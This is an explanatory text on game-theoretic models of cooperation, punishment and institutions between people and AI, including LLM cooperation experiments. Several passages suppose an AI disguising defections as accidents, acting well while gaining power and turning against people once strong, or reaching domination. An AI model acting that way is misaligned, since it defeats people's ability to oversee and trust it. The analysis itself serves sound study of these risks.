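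Counting bad results over a longer period works better. A person who cooperates unless the last ten rounds contain two or more bad results would rarely punish an honest system, because a system with a 2 per cent fault rate produces that many faults in ten rounds only 1.6 per cent of the time. The rule limits exploitation but does not end it, since a calculating system could still defect once in every ten rounds. If it had no genuine faults, it would average 3.2 points a round and leave the person with 2.7.

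Investigation can do more than patience because it lets people forgive accidents and defections at different rates. The limit of one-third applies only to forgiving real defections. If people can reliably recognise accidents, they can forgive all of them and still deter defection. But if they forgive everything that looks like an accident, an AI that can disguise more than a third of its defections as accidents does better by defecting. People then have to forgive less, so honest systems are punished for accidents they could not help. The model should include parameters for how well people can tell accidents from defections and how much effort an AI needs to disguise a defection.

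Faults in AI systems may also occur at the same time. If a bad update affects every copy of one system, thousands of people will see an apparent defection in the same round. A simulation that draws each player's mistakes independently would spread these faults over time, and could miss a collapse in which many relationships turn hostile at once.

### Paying to punish

Defecting in return is a poor weapon in a group, since it also hurts members who did nothing wrong. Many models therefore let players pay to fine a particular defector. (The fines here come from other players; an authority that imposes them is an institution.)

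In a public goods game with groups of five, each player can contribute 1 point to a pot, which is tripled and split equally among the group. Players can then pay 0.3 points to take 1 point from a defector. In a group with three punishers, one cooperator who never punishes and one defector, everyone receives 2.4 points from the pot. After each punisher fines the defector once, the cooperator has 1.4 points, each punisher has 1.1 and the defector has −0.6. The fines make defection unprofitable, but the cooperator who never punishes still earns more than the punishers, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

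When no defectors are left, punishers and other cooperators earn the same, so their shares drift at random. With these payoffs, defectors can invade a population of contributors once punishers make up less than a tenth of it. Recovery is difficult because a lone punisher in a group with four defectors gets a payoff of −1.6.

Experiments with people have also found that punishing is bad for the punisher. Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008) reports on a modified prisoner's dilemma, run by researchers from Harvard and the Stockholm School of Economics, in which people who used costly punishment did not benefit from it. Discover Magazine's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes two such studies, neither longer than ten rounds, in which the option to punish kept cooperation stable but left the players poorer. Short experiments are likely to make punishment look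 worse than it would in a long relationship, because the fines come early and the benefit of better behaviour builds up later.

A fined player may also retaliate. If they spend 0.3 to fine the punisher in return, the punisher loses 1.3 in total instead of 0.3. Punishment can still survive. Wolff (2012) found that the mix of behaviour usually seen in public goods experiments could persist in an evolutionary model even though punishment and counter-punishment were both costly.

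Excluding free-riders from the benefits avoids part of the problem. Suppose two contributors in the group of five face three defectors, and each contributor pays 0.3 per defector to either fine or exclude them. Each contributor ends up with −0.7 after fining them, but with 1.1 after excluding them, because the pot is split two ways instead of five. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) showed that exclusion can overcome both the difficulty of starting from a few punishers and the second-order problem, even when it is costly and sometimes fails. Exclusion requires a benefit that the group can withhold, which rules out goods such as a stable climate.

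### Who may punish whom

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) offered a different explanation of how punishment could begin. Its model uses the payoffs above and draws groups of five from a population of 100. Besides cooperators, defectors and punishers, the population can include loners, who stay out of the game and receive 1 point. Players copy those who earn more, and new strategies appear so rarely that the population is nearly always all one type.

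The population spent 72 per cent of its time with everyone punishing when participation was optional, but practically all of its time with everyone defecting when participation was compulsory. The difference comes from loners, who earn 1 point by staying out and so take over a population of defectors, who all earn 0. Once most people stay out, the few who take part play in groups smaller than the multiplier, where people get back more from their own contribution than they put in, as in Wardil and Amaral's shrinking groups. A single cooperator or punisher among loners then takes over about 7 per cent of the time. Defectors soon replace cooperators, and the cycle begins again, but they do not replace punishers. Cooperators can replace punishers only by chance, which happens in about 1 per cent of attempts, so the population gets into the punishing state much more easily than it gets out.

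Punishing more kinds of player did not help. When Hauert and colleagues let punishers fine loners as well, a single punisher's chance of taking over a population of loners fell from 7 to 0.5 per cent, and the share of time in which punishers prevailed fell to 40 per cent. Fining cooperators who failed to punish made little difference, because punishers, cooperators and defectors were rarely present together, and without a defector in the group nobody could see who would have failed to punish. As an exception, punishers could persist in the compulsory game if new strategies appeared often, because this supplied a steady stream of defectors, which kept non-punishing cooperators from displacing the punishers.

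In the model, only cooperators could punish, and they could punish only defectors. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed this restriction in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. In cross-cultural experiments, people who contribute little sometimes pay to punish those who contribute a lot. Rand and Nowak let every player cooperate, defect or stay out, and separately choose whether to punish each of these three types, which gives 24 strategies. Across 100,000 random sets of parameters, average cooperation was 34 per cent without punishment, 87 per cent when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished, and 34 per cent with all 24 strategies.

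Punishment now protected every type equally, so each stage of the cycle became as hard to leave as the cooperative one. Loners who punished cooperators could stop cooperators from replacing them, and defectors could do the same to loners. Players could not safely give up punishing, even though everyone would have earned more without it. Cooperation was most common where fines were small, averaging 0.11 in parameter sets with more than 65 per cent cooperation, compared with 7.45 overall.

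Rand and Nowak also tested the idea that loners are responsible for antisocial punishment. In online experiments, people who opted out of a voluntary game contributed less when they had to play, and they punished high contributors more. In later field experiments, however, free-riders did most of the antisocial punishing, while people who opted out tended to avoid punishing anyone.

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, examined a case between these two. Players who take part can punish one another for cooperating or for defecting, but loners neither punish nor receive punishment, which leaves nine strategies. In a 2025 review of this work, García and Traulsen report that under strong selection these nine strategies produce the same level of cooperation as the original four. Defectors can still punish cooperators, but they can no longer keep loners out, and loners can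 no longer keep cooperators out, so loners can again replace defectors and cooperators can then replace loners.

They argue that a game's rules should follow from the situation it represents. If the game represents a group hunt, someone who stayed at home didn't see who did their share and has no basis for punishing anyone. For people and AI systems, the question is what each side can still do after leaving. A dismissed AI agent may or may not keep its access to the company's files, and a customer who has left may or may not be able to sue. In the three models, whether punishment helped at all depended on details like these.

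Even a loner who punishes nobody may affect those who stay in the game. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, used the four original strategies but let each loner add to the common pot or take from it. When loners had no effect on the pot, punishers dominated the population 86 per cent of the time. This figure is higher than in 2007 because the copying rule and the selection strength are different. When each loner took 1 point from the pot, punishers dominated only 13 per cent of the time and loners 85 per cent. An AI system that stops working for people but still competes with them for electricity would be a harmful loner of this kind.

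Players can also pool their money to punish. García and Traulsen (2019) allowed both funds that punish defectors and funds that punish cooperators in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. When players could not see which funds existed, the funds that punished cooperators lowered cooperation. When they could see them, the population settled into a stable mixture of supporters, who paid for the fund against defectors, and opportunists, who cooperated only where that fund existed. With groups of five, a multiplier of 3 and a fee of 0.7, the paper's formula puts supporters at 23 per cent of the population, but 73 per cent of groups contain at least one and therefore have a fund. Opportunists avoid the fee, but they do not take over because a group made up entirely of opportunists has no fund and no cooperation.

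### Threats between unequal sides

A threat works only if the target would lose more from the punishment than it gained by defecting, and if the other side would carry out the punishment. In the example game, the victim of a defection can give up k points to take L points from the defector. If the victim does so, both players return to cooperation. If not, both defect from then on.

The defector gains 2, so the threat deters when L is at least 2. For the victim, punishing restores cooperation, which is worth 2 points more than mutual defection in every later round. The victim will therefore punish if

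k ≤ (R−P) × δ/(1−δ).

The right-hand side is 18 at δ = 0.9 and 2 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.3 it is about 0.86, so a punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff by a small enough amount can sustain cooperation even where defecting in return cannot. The values below illustrate a person threatening an AI at δ = 0.3, where the AI would gain from defecting if the only penalty were permanent mutual defection.

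| Situation | Loss to the AI (L) | Cost to the person (k) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can suspend the AI's computing | 6 | 0.5 | The threat deters |
| The AI can get computing elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | The AI defects, because the loss is too small |
| The person needs the AI for essential work | 6 | 3 | The AI defects, because punishing costs the person too much |

People can therefore lose power either because they cannot hurt the AI enough or because they cannot bear what they would lose by hurting it. Stronger sanctions help only with the first problem; for the second, people would need a substitute for the AI's work. A simulation in which every player gives up the same fixed amount to punish, as in the public goods models, does not separate the two problems.

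The threat of retaliation also fails when both sides know a round is the last, because the victim has no future cooperation to restore. Some people punish anyway, out of anger or principle, and modellers who want to include them have to specify that preference explicitly.

### Open conflict and pre-emption

War is the most severe threat and the one that does the most damage when triggered by mistake. Suppose two players cooperate at δ = 0.99, but in each round there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them misreads the other and starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The expected value of the relationship falls from 300 points to about 151. If each misreading instead led to a single round of mutual defection, the pair would lose only a few points in total. Models such as Mohseni's can represent the severity of war because they include each side's losses from conflict, but they must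 also include a rate of false alarms to show the expected losses from relying on the threat.

Conflict can begin without any defection if one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI compete for 100 points, and war would take 20 from each side. People would win a war today with probability 0.8, so war now is worth 60 to them and nothing to the AI. In the next round, their chance of winning will fall to 0.4 and war will be worth only 20 to them, so the AI could offer them as little as 20 and they would have to accept.

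If people wait, they earn 3 points from one more round of cooperation and then perhaps 20, much less than the 60 they could get by fighting now. Both sides would prefer a peaceful split of 70 for people and 30 for the AI but, as in Mohseni's model, the side gaining power can't credibly promise it.

A gradual shift is less dangerous. If people expect to end up with only what a war would get them, another round of peace gives them 3 points, but they lose 1 point for each percentage point their chance of winning falls. They do better to wait as long as that chance falls by less than 3 percentage points a round. Peace can therefore last if the AI's power grows more slowly, or if people get a larger share of the gains while they are still strong. The AI could also give people 40 points before the sudden shift. They would then get 63 by waiting, and the AI would keep 40 instead of getting nothing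 from a war. This works only if the AI cannot take the points back later.

The side gaining strength has the opposite incentive. It does better to avoid a fight until its odds improve, whatever it intends to do afterwards. An AI's good behaviour while its power is growing is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. A generous player that judges the AI only by its record may trust it too much.

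Most retaliation rules in simulations, from tit for tat to the fines in public goods games, respond only to past moves. Players who follow them never strike first on the basis of a forecast, even when the balance of power is changing fast. To study pre-emption, the modeller has to give players an estimate of future strength and let them act on it. Errors in that estimate can start a war, just as misreading a move can.

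## Testing institutions inside a simulation

The punishments described so far are moves that players make against each other. If an authority imposes the penalty instead, it becomes one of the rules of the game. A modeller can then test the institution as an experimental treatment, switching it on in some runs and off in others.

### Changing one rule

Comparing runs with and without an institution is informative only if everything else stays the same, including the players, their starting strategies, the update rule and the underlying payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues also require that a mechanism not prevent any move that was possible before or create points that were not already in the game. A rule that gave every cooperator 3 extra points from outside the game would raise cooperation in almost any simulation, so testing it would teach us little.

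The modeller next lets the players adapt, because a rule that works on the starting population may stop working once strategies spread, and then adds newcomers designed to exploit the rule.

A mediator is a program that chooses moves for any player who delegates to it. If it always cooperates and everyone delegates, each player earns 3 points. A newcomer who chooses its own move and defects earns 5, so its strategy spreads until nobody delegates. A better mediator cooperates only if both players have delegated, and otherwise defects. Players who delegate then earn 3 points with each other, but the same newcomer earns only 1 against them. Both mediators would get perfect scores in a simulation without newcomers.

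### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an authority detects defection with probability q and fines the defector f points. In the example game, defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 point more against a defector. Cooperation is therefore a best reply to either move, even in a single round, if qf ≥ 2. An authority that catches half of all defections needs a fine of at least 4 points.

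A smaller fine may still have some effect. If a share x of the population cooperates, a defector earns on average 1 + x points more than a cooperator before the fine. When qf is between 1 and 2, the population settles where 1 + x = qf, so half the players cooperate at qf = 1.5. When qf is below 1, nobody cooperates. A researcher who tests only one fine could conclude that fines do nothing, work partly or solve the problem, depending on the size chosen.

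Authorities also make mistakes. If they fine cooperators with probability e, the condition becomes

(q − e)f ≥ 2.

If the authority fines defectors with probability q = 0.5 and mistakenly fines cooperators with probability e = 0.1, the smallest fine that deters defection is 5 points. Cooperators then lose an average of half a point a round to mistaken fines and keep 2.5. In general, the smallest fine that works makes them lose 2e/(q−e) a round. If e is half of q, they lose 2 points and keep 1, which is what everyone earns when all defect and there is no authority. If e is higher but still below q, the fine can produce full cooperation, but everyone earns less than when all defect without an authority.

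Detecting defectors also lowers players' payoffs. Suppose an inspection always flags a defector but also wrongly flags a cooperator one time in five. Each inspection deducts 1 point, shared among all players, and the fine is 5 points.

| Chance of inspection | Share who cooperate | Points per round if fines are lost | Points per round if everyone shares the fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
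| 0.25 | 0 per cent | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 60 per cent | 1.0 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 100 per cent | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 100 per cent | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100 per cent | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The cooperation rate is the same at inspection rates of 0.5 and 1, but if fines are lost, inspecting everyone takes away half of players' points. Inspecting a quarter of players is the worst policy because everyone still defects, one player in four pays a fine each round, and the inspections cost money.

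Inspecting only one player in ten but fining 25 points deters defection equally well and cuts the inspection cost from 0.5 to 0.1 points. Cooperators still lose an average of half a point a round to mistaken fines. The larger fine works only if players can pay it. An AI system that owns nothing cannot, which is one of Salib and Goldstein's reasons for letting AI systems hold property.

### Paying the enforcer and keeping it honest

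*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) includes the cost of enforcement in a model of how institutions spread. Firms that employ both people and AI agents adopt rival sets of rules. Under the replicator equation, each set becomes more or less common depending on its fitness, which is the benefit it brings to both kinds of agent minus the cost of monitoring, sanctions, coordination and keeping the rules up to date. Suppose a system of fines raises the average payoff from 1 to 3 at a cost of 1.2. Its fitness is 1.8, so it would displace having no rules, which yields 1. It would lose to a custom such as tit for tat if that reached an average payoff of 2.5 at a cost of 0.2, for a fitness of 2.3.

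Harré's worked example is a graduated sanction, one of the principles that Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that manage shared resources well. Each time an agent defects, it loses λ points for each of its earlier defections. In the example game, with λ = 0.5, defecting is no longer worthwhile after four defections. Harré expects forward-looking AI agents to avoid even early violations because penalties accumulate. But the penalty applies only if the agent defects again, so an agent that plans ahead should defect while it still gains from doing so, then stop. Against cooperators, its four defections gain it 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, 5 in all. If it can return under a new name after each defection, it avoids the penalty entirely. A simulation of this rule should therefore include a newcomer that can change its identity.

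The model counts what enforcement costs but assumes that the enforcer does its job. Suppose instead that it lets off a share d of the defectors it catches, perhaps because they bribe it or because they are copies of the same AI system. The fine then has to be

f = 2/(q(1−d) − e).

With q = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the fine needed to deter defection is 5 if the enforcer is honest, 6.7 if it lets off a fifth of defectors, and 20 if it lets off three-fifths. If it lets off four-fifths, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to be fined, so no fine deters defection.

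A defector facing a fine of 5 would pay a bribe of up to 5. If δ is 0.9, the enforcer's job is worth nine rounds of future wages. If taking a bribe also carries an even chance of losing that job, the enforcer stays honest when its wage is at least about 1.1 points a round. For a fine of 25, the wage has to be about 5.6, which may cancel the saving from fewer inspections. Somebody also has to catch the enforcer, and the modeller must decide whether to simulate that second enforcer or assume it is honest.

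### Six language models under four kinds of institution

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, puts the same players under several institutions. Its four games are these:

| Game | What the players choose | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Traveller's dilemma | A price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but if the prices differ, the lower bidder gains 2 and the other loses 2 | 5 each | 2 each |
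| Trust game | One player invests or not, and the other shares the return or keeps it | 10 each | 4 each |
| Public goods game | Three players contribute or not | 1.5 each | 1 each |

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own total points. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

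Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under the two reputation systems, partners changed every round. The simpler system showed a partner's recent record, and the fuller one also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediators and contracts, each player designed a proposal, the players voted, and each could use or refuse the winning proposal. A contract could transfer points between players depending on their moves but could not create any.

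The scores below measure how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated fully.

| Institution | Equal mix of the six models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
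| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most of the small gain without an institution came from GPT-4o, the oldest model. It cooperated about half the time in three of the games, while the other models almost always defected.

The reported margins of error are 0.14 for repetition, 0.08 for mediators and 0.04 for contracts, so the lead of contracts over reputation is much more certain than the lead of mediators over repetition. The averages also don't show how the models divided the gains. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

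### Why adaptation raised the scores

In the second column, the population starts with equal shares of the six models and goes through 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, as if users kept switching to models that earn more. Only the shares change, because the models don't learn.

Under these institutions, models that fail to cooperate tend to earn less. For instance, GPT-4o often did not delegate to the winning mediator and scored only 0.24 under that institution. As such models disappear, the rest are paired with partners that use the institution properly, and the average score rises. Without an institution, the same process removes the models that sometimes cooperate, so the score falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

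The result probably depends on the starting mix. In CoopEval's version of the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, two grim-trigger players expect 10 points each. A grim-trigger player expects 4 against a defector, who gets 7, and two defectors get 5 each. Grim trigger therefore spreads only if it makes up more than a quarter of the starting population. Five reasonably cooperative models out of six would put the population well above that threshold, but one out of six would leave it below, and the same dynamics would then remove the cooperative model. Starting from populations in which most players defect would test this.

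They leave another test to future work, which is to add agents built or trained specifically for these games. Replicator dynamics can only increase the share of players already present, so if none of the six models looks for loopholes in a contract, a score of 1.00 does not show that the contract has none.

The ranking could also change if running contracts and mediators used up some of the possible gain. In CoopEval, they work perfectly and use up none of it. In the mixed population, contracts would lose their lead over repetition if running them took more than about a fifth of the possible gain. After replicator dynamics, 1 per cent would be enough.

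### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under these institutions, but this does not guarantee that players will reach it. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all of them. If there is a contract, players in that equilibrium refuse it.

The institutions differ in how much a player must assume about the other players. A good contract can make cooperation the better move whatever anyone else does. The models' proposals did this 94 per cent of the time in the public goods game and 81 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The vote also helped, because the group needed only one good proposal. With a mediator, players also had to decide whether to delegate, and the weaker models often made the wrong choice.

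Repetition requires players to expect that their partner will later reward cooperation and punish defection. Reputation requires more, because a stranger has to do the punishing and must judge whether an earlier defection was itself a justified punishment. The models handled reputation badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected, so a few defectors could spoil many players' records.

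The models also did not respond to future payoffs as the theory predicts. Raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference under repetition, and under reputation, lower values of δ went with more cooperation. The condition δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) would not have predicted either pattern.

Part of the difference may come from the round of proposals and voting that mediators and contracts included but repetition and reputation did not. Proposing a cooperative contract might make a model more likely to cooperate even if nobody enforced it. A control in which players propose and vote on non-binding agreements would separate this effect from the effect of enforcement.

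CoopEval cannot show how people would behave under these institutions, with each other or with AI. All its players are language models, and their instructions exclude concern for anyone else. People cooperate fairly often even in single-round games, so an institution would have less room to increase cooperation. They may also refuse a contract they think unfair, or keep a promise that nobody enforces. The institutions might also rank differently with people. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment, using a different game, in which people gave somewhat more when the return would come from a third party rather than from the person they had helped.

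### Trading rules as a treatment

Many simulations contain an institution that the modeller never thought of as one, such as the order in which players move. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how much such rules matter in a small market, with four language models acting as buyers and sellers. The four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50 points, and the four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome was three trades with a total surplus of 120 points. The experiment changed only the trading rules, keeping the values, costs and payoff instructions the same. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each rule.

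| Trading rule | Share of possible surplus | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed offers, matched centrally | 88.6 per cent | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction: traders arrive one by one | 71.5 per cent | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 per cent | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 per cent | 1.41 |
| Random pairs bargain | 56.4 per cent | 1.91 |

The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers got 84 per cent of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14 per cent when buyers did. The side that posted prices tended to make offers so attractive that the other side got most of the surplus.

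Some of these differences would arise with any players. When buyers and sellers bargain in random pairs, with each buyer equally likely to meet each seller, players who made every profitable trade would average at most 101 points a period, or 84 per cent of the maximum. The random pairing therefore explains about 16 of the 44 percentage points lost under this rule, and the models' failure to agree explains the other 28. In a call market, traders who bid their true values would get the full 120 points, so the whole loss there comes from the players.

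The trading rule that worked best depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 per cent in the call market, 81 per cent in bargaining and 35 per cent in the double auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81 per cent in the double auction and 33 per cent in bargaining. A study that used only one of these rules could have ranked either model first, depending on the rule. The market has no move that corresponds to defection, so these figures are weak evidence about cooperation itself. They are still a reason to vary background rules, such as who moves first, in simulations of cooperation.

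### Letting players choose to be sanctioned

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided which institution the players faced. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let language models choose. It adapted a public goods experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined either a group with sanctions or a group without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The experiment multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend 1 token to add 1 to another member's total or subtract 3 from it.

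| Player | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93 per cent, in the final rounds | Close to none by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 per cent | 0 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 per cent | 0 per cent |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 per cent | 69 per cent |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48 per cent | 51 per cent |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43 per cent | 7 per cent |
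| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70 per cent | 30 per cent |

The last five rows show reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models struggle to cooperate. References to equilibrium strategies and free-riding appeared far more often in the written explanations of models whose cooperation collapsed than in those of the cooperative models.

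The results vary more than the paper's title suggests. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, although it contributed only about half its tokens. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens with more reasoning. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. In CoopEval's single-round games, which used newer models, the non-reasoning models also defected. This might be due to newer training or to the instructions. CoopEval told models to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal.

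Because the models chose their own group, the study cannot show that sanctions caused the cooperation. Llama may have joined the sanctioning group because it was going to contribute anyway. It rarely punished anyone. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished, while people did the opposite. To measure the effect of sanctions, a researcher would have to assign some copies of a model to the sanctioning group and others to the group without sanctions.

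The sanctions could also do harm. If nobody contributed and nobody used sanctions, each player would have 40 tokens a round. At high effort, o3-mini averaged 37, even though it contributed more than any other reasoning model.

### Players who write their own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets the players make the institution themselves. Five language-model agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish a round and starves once its catch and savings run out. Fish left in the lake double in number each round, up to the lake's capacity. In the treated runs, agents can propose laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the agents its effects, and the proposal becomes law if a majority votes for it. In the control runs, agents can talk just as much but cannot make laws,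 so communication alone cannot explain a difference between the two sets of runs.

Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models. The table shows how many communities lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Condition | Fish the lake can sustain per round (35 needed) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5 per cent | 75.0 per cent |
| Pressure | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
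| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

The evidence that laws help under abundance is suggestive but not firm. Laws helped in 12 of the 15 matched pairs of runs whose outcomes differed, and hurt in the other 3. The p-value is 0.035 on its own and 0.21 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made.

In the scarcest condition, 28 units feed exactly four agents, so the group could have survived by removing one member. Across the three conditions, laws that visibly removed a named agent made up 17 per cent of proposals. Only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposed catch limits. In the scarcest condition, 91 of the 118 proposed removal laws would have removed at least two agents, more than the shortage required, and one of those 91 passed.

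Rehm then took one law from a run and changed only when its removal clause took effect. Voters approved the law 8 per cent of the time when it would remove an agent at once and the preview named that agent, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. The gap remained when voters saw the full program, and most of them mentioned the removal in their explanations. The ballot preview was thus part of the institution, and it mattered more than whether the agents could make laws at all.

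Three further treatments each changed one feature of the scarcest condition. Letting the models reason at length raised survival without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, as did starting the community with a shared reserve of 100 units. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised it to 15 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant. That agent also enacted fewer laws than the voters had, so the treatment changed the number of laws as well as who decided on them.

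Reasoning and the reserve each had a success rate of 27.5 per cent, but all 11 successful communities with reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 with the reserve kept all five. Both count as successes under Rehm's measure because it excludes only starvation. A modeller who thinks removal is a serious harm would strongly prefer the reserve. The reasoning result also contrasts with the public goods study, because here more reasoning helped the group survive.

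### Too little and too much governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, addresses the whole relationship between people and AI instead of a particular rule. The model has no players who choose moves. It uses equations for how human wellbeing, trust, legitimacy and AI development change over time, and it reports that both too little and too much governance lead to poor results. With a single variable x, the equations reduce to

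dx/dt = b − ax − νx³, where a = s + g + c − m.

Here b is outside support, s is self-limitation, g is governance, c is the penalty for conflict, m is mutual benefit, and the cubic term stops unlimited growth. If a is positive, the system always settles at one resting point. Chakraborty proves a general version of this and concludes that governance makes stability easier to achieve.

That conclusion follows from the plus sign in front of g. If s + c − m is −0.5, the coefficient a is positive when g exceeds 0.5. The same sign also explains why too much governance is harmful. When the cubic term is small, x settles near b/a, so with b = 1 and s + c − m = 0.5, raising g from 0.5 to 4.5 lowers x from 1 to 0.2. Governance in these equations therefore both stabilizes the system and lowers x. The conflict term has the same sign, so the same proof implies that a heavier penalty for conflict also makes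 coexistence more stable.

The simulations use a smaller system with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict.

| Scenario | Coexistence index | Domination by AI | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

The coexistence index rises with human viability, AI development and governance, and falls with conflict. Removing governance therefore lowers the index directly, before it has any effect on humans or AI. Governance strict enough to slow AI development also lowers it. If the index were a simple average of the four parts, losing governance completely would lower it by up to a quarter of the maximum score. The domination and conflict figures are separate measures, but the model also assumes that governance restrains conflict and that weakly governed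 contact adds to it.

Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 starting points, and the result is harder to predict from the assumptions. Of these runs, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit for anyone. The stability theorem cannot explain these three outcomes, because a system that satisfies its condition has only one resting point. The initial level of AI development mattered more than the initial level of governance. The percentages depend on parameters that were not estimated from data, and Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of internal consistency.

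A modeller could test the claim that excessive governance does harm by scoring the same runs on human viability alone. If people still did worse under strict governance than in the baseline, the harm would not depend on counting AI development as a benefit in itself. The inspection example above passes a similar test, because inspecting everyone lowers the players' own points.

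## Running a simulation and checking its results

A simulated fine or contract may appear to work only because of a mistake in the program. Verification means checking that the program matches its description. It should come before validation, which compares the model with real people and AI systems, because a faulty program can match real data by chance.

### Describing the model

Verification needs a written description to check the program against. Many modellers write it using the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which ecologists first published in 2006. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out a revised version with seven parts. The table fills in each part for a small model of the example game.

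| Part | What it contains | Entry for the small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and patterns | The question, and the observations a useful model should reproduce | Can grim trigger spread from 10 per cent of players? Cooperation should rise with δ, as it does in experiments with people |
| 2. Entities, state variables and scales | Who is in the model, what can vary about them and what a time step means | 100 players, each with a strategy and a score. A generation is one match per player |
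| 3. Process overview and scheduling | What happens in which order | Pair everyone, play all matches, then let all players revise at once |
| 4. Design concepts | How the model handles 11 general matters, such as learning and chance | Players learn by copying. Chance affects pairing, match length and copying |
| 5. Initialisation | The state at the start | 10 players use grim trigger and 90 always defect |
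| 6. Input data | Outside data that feed into the run | None |
| 7. Submodels | Every rule in full | A match ends with probability 0.1 after each round. Players copy by the pairwise formula with β = 1 |

Grimm and colleagues want a model's stated purpose to be specific enough for a reader to judge whether the model achieved it. "To explore human-AI cooperation" would be too vague. The design concepts entry they consider most important distinguishes behaviour the modeller imposed from behaviour that arises from the agents' own decisions. In Hintze and Adami's public goods game, for example, the modellers imposed the AIs' mimicry, and only the human contributions evolved.

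They also find that modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind, which is simpler than the one they programmed. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Even a careful description can be ambiguous, so they recommend that it refer readers to the relevant sections of the code.

### Tests with known answers

A unit test runs one small part of the program on a case with a known answer. For example, when a cooperator meets a defector, the payoff function must return 0 for the cooperator and 5 for the defector. A grim-trigger player must still defect 20 rounds after its partner's only defection.

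The random parts of a simulation need a statistical test. At δ = 0.9, matches should last 10 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the average over 10,000 matches should almost always fall between 9.7 and 10.3. An easy mistake is to let a match end before the first round as well as after each round. One match in ten then has no rounds, and the average length drops to 9. A modeller who checked only the share of the population above which grim trigger spreads would miss this mistake, because it multiplies every expected payoff by 0.9 and so leaves that share at 1/17.

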